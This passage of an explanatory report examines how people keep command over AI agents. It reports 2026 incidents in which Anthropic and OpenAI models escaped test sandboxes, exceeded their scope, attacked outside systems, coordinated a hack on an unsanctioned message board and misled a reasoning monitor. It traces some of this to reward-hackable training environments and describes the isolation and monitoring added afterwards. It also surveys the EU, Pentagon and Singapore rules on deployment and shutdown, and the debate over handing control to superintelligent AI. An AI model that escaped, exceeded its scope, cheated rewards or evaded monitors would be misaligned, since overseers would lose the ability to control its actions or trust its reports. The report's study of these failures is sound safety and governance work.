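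The test setup still accounts for much of what happened. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, had complained that agents described as having broken loose had often just followed instructions. Anthropic had told its models to attack, but only fictional targets, so his complaint is only partly right here.

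Isolating tests is not a complete safeguard either, because OpenAI's models broke out of an environment with no direct internet access. Newer models may reduce the risk. In a simulated version of a faulty hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far this applies to real situations, because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

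Anthropic also suspects that flaws in training contributed. Models learn partly by practising in environments that reward them for completing tasks, and in some of these they can earn the reward by cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, and it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

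To test the suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause.

### How the companies paused and restarted their tests

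Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had paused some model work over safety concerns too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Before restarting its tests, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. By 31 August, these tests and most of the training were running again, but some training environments were still waiting for human review. Anthropic was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

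It asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to new practices:

- **Isolation.** Tests have no internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before each one.
- **A trial escape.** The tester first has the model try to get out of the environment, under close human supervision.
- **A solvable task.** The tester checks that the exercise can be completed, because agents often look elsewhere when it can't.
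- **Explicit scope.** The prompt states what the model may and may not do, as instructions and not as claims about the environment.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope ends the exercise and alerts a person if the model exceeds it.

These practices address the mistakes in the Irregular tests fairly directly. Where a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester are to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope. This adds some terms that AISI's test lacked. But Anthropic set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them.

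The practices were written for cybersecurity tests, but the false tip had come from a test of ordinary web tasks. On 9 October, after finding the tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This makes the tests less realistic, a drawback Anthropic had raised in July when it called for a wider discussion of whether such access is worth the risk. AISI has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

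One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. The company also tightened controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow research. Its longer-term plans include regular security testing, a more centralised response to incidents and monitoring of models' reasoning. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that this monitoring shouldn't be the only check, because a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor.

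### METR's investigations

Both companies also gave access to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated a hack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Anthropic found only agents acting alone in its four incidents.

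The investigators looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could redact their account, but METR states that, unless otherwise noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks and covers all four incidents from the Irregular tests. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR had not yet reported any findings when Anthropic announced these terms on 9 September. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed, but METR can extend the investigation only with Anthropic's consent.

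## Laws and official rules on who may deploy and stop a system

Anthropic decided for itself when its tests were safe enough to restart, but governments have begun to write rules on who must be able to refuse, limit or stop an AI system. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties on human oversight don't start until December 2027. A US Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice before anyone may use them. Singapore has published voluntary guidance specifically for agents.

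### What the AI Act requires of makers and deployers

The AI Act gives separate duties to a system's provider (the company that makes it) and its deployer (the person or organisation that uses it under its own authority for work). The oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

Article 14 mainly concerns makers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

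- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The power not to use a system in a particular situation comes close to the 2019 definition of human-in-command. But an overseer who decides not to use a hiring system for one job applicant hasn't decided whether the firm should use it at all.

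Article 14 requires people to approve individual results in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or other bodily features, at least two people must confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. For other systems, people must be able to intervene but don't have to approve each result. Baum and colleagues therefore see their anticipatory oversight as a way for high-risk agents to comply. Under this approach, a person sets limits before the run and inspects the results afterwards.

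The maker can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Recital 73, an introductory passage of the Act, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A payment cap at the bank would meet that description, unlike an instruction in a prompt.

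Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The table lists them, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, alongside the maker's main duties.

| | Maker | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Designs the system for oversight and specifies the measures | Assigns overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need, and informs affected workers and their representatives |
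| During use | Collects information on how the system performs | Follows the maker's instructions, monitors the system, keeps its logs for at least six months, and tells the people it helps to assess |
| When something goes wrong | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that breaks the rules | Informs the maker or distributor and the authorities, and suspends use if the system may present a risk |

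Article 26 requires overseers to have authority as well as training, so an employer that gave an assistant a stop button and ordered her never to press it would not comply, however well it had trained her. The furniture maker's accounts manager would have been a poor choice of overseer because the manager could only approve or reject payments.

The Act's clearest rule on shutdown requires deployers to suspend use of a system when they have reason to think that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. Signs that a hiring system was ranking women lower because of their sex should be enough, since discrimination violates a fundamental right. The deployer would then break the law by continuing to use the system while the maker investigates.

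The Act has fewer rules on who inside an organisation decides to adopt a system. Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own oversight. They must inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The article gives workers no veto, but national law can go further.

### Which systems are high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its maker intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

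Most of the agents described so far fall outside these areas. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by what they do and classes recruitment agents as high-risk. Agents that process invoices are generally not high-risk unless they also assess people's creditworthiness. Coding agents face mostly transparency and cybersecurity rules. Articles 14 and 26 would therefore not cover the furniture maker's invoice agent or the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

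Putting a person in the loop does not take an AI system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, classify a system by its intended purpose. One example is software that ranks job applicants for recruiters who can overrule it. The Commission still counts it as high-risk because the ranking is a main input to the recruiters' decision. There are exemptions for narrow procedural tasks, such as scheduling interviews, but not for systems that build profiles of people.

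If an agent's maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Forbidding them in the terms of service doesn't change this if the maker's examples promote them.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the existing rules for AI systems and models apply, and calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". The 2026 amendments added the term "Agentic AI" to the law without defining it, and only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

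### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Systems in the Annex III areas, including hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law have until 2 August 2028. Legislators said they postponed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

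Older systems can remain exempt from the rules for longer. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring system before December 2027, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption covers both makers and deployers, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

This rule suits a product that stays the same for years, but companies update agents every few weeks. Claude Code's limits on subagents changed five times in just over eight weeks. The amendments don't specify how many small updates add up to a significant change, so a maker may not know when its exemption has ended.

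Nannini and colleagues point out that other laws already apply, such as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing. They also cite guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, which said in February 2026 that an organisation remains responsible for an agent's use of personal data even when the agent acts autonomously.

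### A hiring agent with subagents from two other suppliers

Suppose the furniture maker advertises 12 workshop jobs and receives 600 applications. It rents an agent from a recruitment company to rank them. The agent starts one subagent from a testing company to score applicants' written answers and another from a calendar company to arrange interviews. The human resources (HR) manager sees a ranked list and decides whom to invite. Assume that it is 2028 and no exemption for older systems applies.

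The furniture maker is the deployer, because it uses the agent under its own authority. It must appoint an overseer, tell applicants about the system and suspend its use if there is a risk. The recruitment company made the main agent and must ensure that the agent meets Article 14.

The suppliers' position is less clear. The testing company might only supply a component, but if it also sells its subagent to employers as a tool for scoring applicants, it makes a high-risk system of its own. The recruitment company, which makes the larger system, could then also be a deployer of the subagent if its agent's calls to the subagent count as using it under the company's authority. If the furniture maker hired an agency to run the whole selection, the agency would be a deployer, and it's uncertain whether the furniture maker would be one too. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification do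 not settle these points. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned further guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain.

A deployer also legally becomes a maker if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the furniture maker has its ordinary office agent screen the applicants, a use the agent's maker had clearly excluded. The furniture maker would then take on a maker's duties, including design and technical documentation. A small firm could hardly meet those duties alone, but under the 2026 amendments the original maker would not have to help if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

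### Whether a stop must reach the subagents

Article 14 requires a way to stop "the system" but doesn't mention subagents, so whether the stop must cover them depends on whether they are part of the system. The Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. This includes agents that work through linked actions, so that a maker can't avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless.

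On that reading, the scoring subagent is part of the system because its scores feed into the ranking. If the HR manager pressed stop and the subagent kept scoring applicants, the system would not have halted. Article 26 supports the same conclusion, because a firm that must suspend use of a hiring system hasn't done so while part of the system is still assessing people.

The scheduling subagent is harder to classify. The draft lets a procedural function keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and doesn't materially influence how anyone examines an application. A scheduler that only offers interview times would probably qualify. But if it also reports that an applicant took three days to reply, and the main agent lowers her ranking because of this, the scheduler influences the decision and a stop should cover it too.

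The stop must also leave the system in a safe state, which may take more than ending every process at once. If the scheduler has invited 40 people to interviews that will no longer take place, someone or something has to tell them. The recruitment company could design the stop to end scoring and rejection emails immediately but let the scheduler send cancellations before it shuts down.

This is the most natural reading of the Act, but it isn't settled law. The Commission wrote the passage on linked agents to explain which systems are high-risk, and did not discuss stop buttons. *Intentionality Unlocked* (EPD, 2026) described the Commission's guidelines on 3 September, when they were still a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

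The scoring subagent runs on the testing company's computers, so the recruitment company can cut the connection but can't necessarily end a job already running. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information, capabilities and technical access it needs to comply. If stopping the system has to include stopping its subagents, the agreement should provide a way to do that. Since the 2026 amendments, authorities can impose fines for breaching this duty. The duty doesn't cover free, open-source components other than general-purpose models, so a free, open-source scheduler might come with no agreement.

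*Regulating AI Agents* doubts that such duties will be enough. It argues that the Act assumes clearly separate roles and systems with stable boundaries, whereas agents widen the gaps between what model makers, system makers and deployers know. In the hiring case, the testing company knows how it scores answers, the recruitment company knows how much the scores count, and only the furniture maker sees who gets an interview.

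### Whether a new subagent is a new deployment

The AI Act sets a test for substantial modifications to a system, but doesn't treat each new subagent as a deployment that someone must approve. A change made after the system is on the market is a substantial modification if the maker did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the system.

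Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to agents. They think an agent that chooses from a documented catalogue of tools does not modify the system, provided the maker foresaw, tested and assessed those choices. If the same reasoning applies to subagents, the hiring agent's changes would probably be classified as follows.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A second copy of the scoring subagent, to clear a backlog | No, if the maker planned for it |
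| A different scheduler from a list the maker tested | No |
| A scheduler that isn't on the list | Only if it affects compliance or the system's purpose |
| A subagent that searches the web for applicants' pasts, which the agent found for itself | Probably |

The web search is the most serious change because it adds a way of judging people that the maker never assessed. The Commission's draft lists background checks on applicants as high-risk in their own right and allows no exemption, because they involve profiling.

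If the furniture maker's IT colleague had connected that subagent, the firm would probably have become the maker of the modified system. The recruitment company would have to provide documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, but the furniture maker would be responsible for the result. If the agent connected the subagent by itself, no person or company made the modification in the ordinary sense. Neither the Act nor the draft guidelines address this case, but the recruitment company is the most likely to be responsible, since it sold an agent that could add subagents without limit.

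A log can at least record the creation of a new subagent. Nannini and colleagues are more concerned about gradual drift, in which an agent's behaviour changes as it accumulates memories or finds new ways to combine its tools. EU product law fits this kind of change badly because it treats a modification as a single event, such as a software update. They recommend that makers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a set threshold. In their view, nobody can lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose drift is impossible to trace. They wrote in April, when the duties were four months away, but for hiring agents the duties now start in December 2027.

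### Two approvals for an autonomous weapon

Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has required a named official to approve certain weapons before it starts using them. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement. The department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

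Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve development. For the fielding decision, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Before development, the officials examine whether the planned design will let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and before fielding they examine whether tests, training and procedures have shown that it does.

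Neither approval authorises an attack. A commander still has to decide whether to use the weapon in a particular operation, in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander can't field a weapon without the senior officials' approval. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not mean that a person must approve every target.

If the furniture maker adopted this structure, the owner would decide whether to have a hiring agent built, and would decide again after a trial on old applications. The HR manager would then decide, for each vacancy, whether the agent was suitable. Article 14 requires that the manager have a similar choice in each situation, but the Act doesn't require the owner's two decisions.

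The directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, or else break it off or ask the operator for further input. If the way the system operates changes, including through machine learning, testers must check its safety features again. This addresses drift more directly than anything in the AI Act, although retesting is easier for a military that controls its own weapons than for a firm that rents software from three companies.

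The senior review doesn't cover certain defensive systems that a person supervises, such as those that protect ships or bases from missile attacks too fast for a person to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The review is required by an internal directive, which binds the Defense Department but not other countries or private companies, and the department can change it without new legislation.

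International rules are at a much earlier stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years at UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they have disagreed over whether any rules should be legally binding.

### What Singapore asks organisations to settle first

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Unlike the AI Act, it covers agents of every kind, so it would apply to the invoice agent as well as the hiring agent. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

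The framework starts with whether an agent suits the task. An organisation should consider how much error the task can tolerate, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent could reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone could reverse its actions. A firm that considered these points for the invoice agent would have noticed that a full bank login let the agent make irreversible payments.

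If the organisation goes ahead, it should settle several matters before the agent starts:

- **Limits.** The agent should have only the tools and data it needs, and fixed procedures should restrict its freedom where the task allows.
- **Identity.** Each agent should have an identity of its own, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that the organisation can trace what it did and on whose authority.
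- **Responsibility.** The organisation should divide duties among its managers, technical staff and users, and agree with outside suppliers on theirs.
- **Checkpoints.** People should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the organisation should check whether those approvals still work as people come to rely on the agent.
- **Shutdown.** There should be a way to take the agent offline and contain the damage if it malfunctions.

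The organisation should then test the agent, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it. For example, it could run the hiring agent on last year's applications, then on one vacancy, with a person reading every rejection before it goes out.

Of the three, this framework is the closest to the finance director's arrangement in the furniture example, because it treats approval as one of several limits set in advance. Its weakness is that nobody enforces it. A firm can skip the first step, as the furniture maker did, without breaking any of its rules.

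### How the three approaches treat the four powers

| Power | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Directive 3000.09 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The deployer decides whether to adopt the system, and overseers must be able not to use it in a particular situation | Named senior officials approve the weapon before development and before fielding, and a commander decides on each use | The organisation first assesses whether an agent suits the task |
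| Scope | The maker defines the purpose and instructions, and the deployer must follow them | The weapon must stay within the limits its commander and operator intended | The organisation restricts tools, data and freedom of action |
| Delegation | No express rule on subagents, but the maker needs written agreements with suppliers | No separate rule on one system assigning work to another | Each agent has a traceable identity, and the organisation agrees on responsibilities with suppliers |
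| Shutdown | Overseers must be able to stop the system, and the deployer must suspend use if there is a risk | Operators need clear procedures for deactivating it, and it must break off or ask for input if it can't keep within its limits | The organisation prepares a way to take the agent offline |

The directive is strictest about deployment. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must be assessed before it is sold, but the maker of a hiring system normally does the assessment itself, and the employer that buys the system needs no further permission. Stricter rules for weapons are reasonable given what a weapon can do. But a hiring agent could assess thousands of people without anyone outside the two companies having agreed to its use.

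The AI Act goes furthest on shutdown, because it can require a deployer both to be able to stop a system and to suspend it. But Article 14 doesn't generally require automatic limits like those Knight Capital had to have under the market access rule. Without such a limit, a person has to notice the problem first, and by then an agent may have rejected several hundred applicants.

All three are weakest on delegation. Singapore's guidance addresses it most directly, but is only advisory. The AI Act probably requires a stop to reach the scoring subagent, but the furniture maker would be unwise to wait for a court to confirm this. It could ask the recruitment company for a contract that lists the permitted subagents, requires the firm's consent before a new one sees any applications, and guarantees a stop that reaches the suppliers' computers. The HR manager could also test the stop button before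 the first applicant's file goes in.

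## The 2026 dispute over whether people should always keep command

The AI Act, the Pentagon's weapons directive and Singapore's framework all assume that people should be able to refuse, limit or stop an AI system. In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether people should keep that power over superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human intelligence.

The argument had started the month before. On 22 October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a Harvard lecture against what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably take over the running of society. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Also in October, the essayist Scott Alexander defended an idea known as handoverism. *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) summarises it as the view that people, while still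 putting their own interests first, might serve those interests best by letting aligned AI (AI that shares human goals) take control. Alexander distinguishes this from successionism, the view that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at human expense.

### What the executives said

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and didn't estimate how many employees held this view.

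Mills compared it with earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions.

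The rivals she quoted had spoken before her story came out, and neither had named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

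Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He also called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, on which his view was "mixed". In many such cases he thought more autonomy was clearly desirable and would save lives. But he said some deployments might have to slow or stop so that people could adapt to job losses, and that AI's freedom to build the next AI might need limits.

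He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", a line Mills quoted in a second story, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, took his side on this. Axios stood by its report.

Wang, Altman and Amodei therefore all publicly opposed letting AI govern, but whether Amodei had always done so remained in dispute. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer from his writing that he supported a handover. The February remark fits Amodei's distinction fairly well, because driving a car is both life-critical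 and a task. The 2024 essay fits it less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he offered that idea only as one possibility.

Everyone involved also had a commercial interest. Anthropic's shares had started trading the week before, and Mills reported that some AI leaders privately feared talk of a handover would add to a public backlash. The permissions and defaults a company gives its agents are stronger evidence of its intentions than its statements about human control.

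### What the Manchester Compact would commit states to

Five days later, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

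- AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers disclose what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

So far the proposed compact commits no state to anything. The government published no treaty text and did not say whether the compact would be legally binding or what would happen to a country that ignored it. Most of the duties would fall on companies, so states that adopted the guardrails as they stand would presumably have to make developers report incidents and admit independent inspectors.

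The guardrails are also narrower than Burnham's principle. The first covers the power to shut a system down, but none gives anyone, including a government, the right to refuse a deployment, and none mentions agents that start other agents. Some of this may change when the UK's AISI publishes its proposed standards, due before the G20 meets in Miami.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee even the first guardrail. AISI's leaders wrote in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November that there were "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

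On the same day as Burnham's announcement, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say the aim is to keep people in control. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

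### The case for always keeping command

In 2025, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Mitchell and Ghosh later co-wrote the position paper on how agents wear down human oversight. The 2025 paper argues that the risks to people increase as they give an agent more control. It grades agents by how much they decide for themselves and opposes only the highest grade, agents that can write and run their own code without limits set by people. In one of its examples, from 1980, US warning computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People found the error by comparing the alarm with other warning systems, a check that a fully automatic response would not have included.

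This argument is about safety, so better AI could weaken it. A stronger version is that people are entitled to run their own affairs even when someone else would run them better. An adult may ignore a financial adviser who is nearly always right, and a country doesn't lose its right to self-government because a foreign power has more competent ministers. Amodei similarly compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he rejects even if it is more efficient. OpenAI adds that alignment would not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

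People can keep command without driving every car or approving every payment, as the finance director did by setting limits on the invoice agent. The harm comes when the four powers themselves slow things down or people use them badly, and in medicine or disaster relief many people could die as a result.

### The case for delegating under democratic control

Amodei's stated position allows more delegation, provided that AI remains subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Democracies already delegate this way. A parliament may let a central bank set interest rates because the bank does it better, while keeping the right to change the bank's mandate. On this view, an AI system could run a power grid or allocate hospital beds as long as elected officials set its aims and could remove it.

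*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei has also suggested that a group of democratic governments might jointly oversee the technology.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such AI at all, which Amodei and his competitors have already decided for everyone. Lovely adds that Amodei expects joint governance to take years, yet has written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year.

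Governing is also hard to separate from completing tasks. Suppose a welfare office lets an agent decide claims for housing benefit. Each claim is a task, but the law leaves some cases open, and if the agent resolves 100,000 of them the same way, it has made policy. Officials could keep the power to govern by reviewing patterns in the agent's decisions and writing new rules, but they would have to know that a pattern existed.

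### The case for letting AI take over where it decides better

Supporters of a handover start with self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and anyone who insists on driving puts others at risk. Mills reports that Amodei and others apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters. On this view, if AI can demonstrably do these things better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. People who die because a less able person kept control also lose their self-determination.

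Alexander takes this furthest in the last of his five versions, titled "God", which Teslo (2026) quotes in *Handing over humanity*. In it, people who have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned let it arrange the world as it sees fit. The argument depends mostly on that condition, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI is fully aligned.

Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Being Against Handoverism*. He doesn't think a handover is a good solution, but he believes that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, no one has yet explained how to have both superintelligence and lasting human command.

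Teslo also asks when most of humanity would have consented to a handover. She estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some form of it, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She bases this impression on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, not on a survey. Voters could in principle choose a handover, but if it were permanent, they would also be choosing for everyone born later.

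### Whether people can take command back

People who favour delegation need it to be reversible. Reversibility matters less for Alexander's final version, because a fully aligned AI would presumably never give people a reason to take back control.

How sure people must be therefore depends on whether they can undo the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is aligned, *G* what people gain if it is, and *L* what they lose if it isn't. A handover is worth the risk, on these terms alone, only if

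*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If people can withdraw the AI before it does much harm, *L* might equal *G*, and they would need to be only more than 50% sure. If they can't withdraw it and *L* is a thousand times *G*, they need to be more than 99.9% sure. The calculation leaves out the value of governing oneself, so someone who believes people should always keep command could accept it and still refuse to give up command.

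Organisations could test reversibility now. A hospital or ministry could withdraw an AI system for a week without warning and measure how well people did the work. Good results would support delegation, at least for that job. If results worsened each year, that would suggest people were losing the ability to take the work back, even if they could still shut the system down. Reversibility would also depend on whether models comply with shutdown when they have a strong reason not to. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine oversight, but given the AISI letter, nobody can yet treat such training as a guarantee.

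### Whether competition forces command away

Ball says that people in the industry accept the "silent consensus" because they think it is inevitable rather than good. A company that keeps people in charge of its agents may lose to one that doesn't, and armies face similar pressure. Amodei himself has said that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first.

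According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball replied that believers in the consensus would have predicted far more joblessness by now than there is. But people can lose command without losing their jobs. The furniture maker's accounts manager still had her job, as did programmers when automatic approval became the default.

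Ball's other test, whether autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, is better. He concedes that if they do, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". Researchers could test this by comparing firms in the same trade that use the same models but leave different decisions to people. If human command costs a firm 1% of its profit, the firm can probably afford to keep it. If it costs 30%, the firm would need a law that also binds its competitors.

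OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows a company can stop despite competition, and it also explains why OpenAI wants shared limits. Whether rivals accept limits that cost them money will be further evidence of how far companies will restrain themselves under competition.

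### Whether people can judge decisions better than their own

Passengers can compare a self-driving car with a human driver by counting crashes, without understanding how either one drives. Mathematicians could accept the proof 1,000 agents wrote without a researcher's direction because a program checked it. When results are this clear, people can recognise a better decision even if they couldn't have made it themselves.

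In many public decisions, by contrast, the results may take decades to appear, and people disagree about which results are better. In the sepsis experiment, a program had to weigh patients' lives against cost, and no record of past success could show which balance was right. An AI system could predict the effects of each option more accurately than any minister, which is a reason to take its forecasts seriously but not to let it choose between the options.

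Experiments could measure how well people can judge the work of an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers can give people AI-written advice on questions that experts could answer but they could not, plant serious errors in some of it, and count how many errors people catch with and without help from another AI. If people catch most errors even when the AI is far more able than they are, delegation with supervision looks feasible. If they catch few, they can neither supervise the AI nor establish that it is aligned by reading its work, so the result would also count against handing over command. OpenAI would similarly tie its first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do.

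### Who answers for harm

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, would hold whoever used the tool responsible. This works as long as somebody decided to use the tool and could have stopped it. Under delegation, the officials who set an AI system's aims would answer for it, as ministers do for their departments, although they could fairly complain if they could not have foreseen what it did.

A full handover to AI would take away people's power to remove whoever harms them, which is part of accountability. Other parts could remain, since a compensation fund could still pay people the AI had harmed, and the AI could explain itself and correct its mistakes. Supporters of a handover might add that human leaders often escape blame anyway.

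Incident records would show how far people are already losing command of AI agents. For each serious incident, investigators could check whether they can name a person who chose to run the agent, knew what it could access and had the means to stop it. The incident reports that Burnham wants from developers would help only if they included those names.
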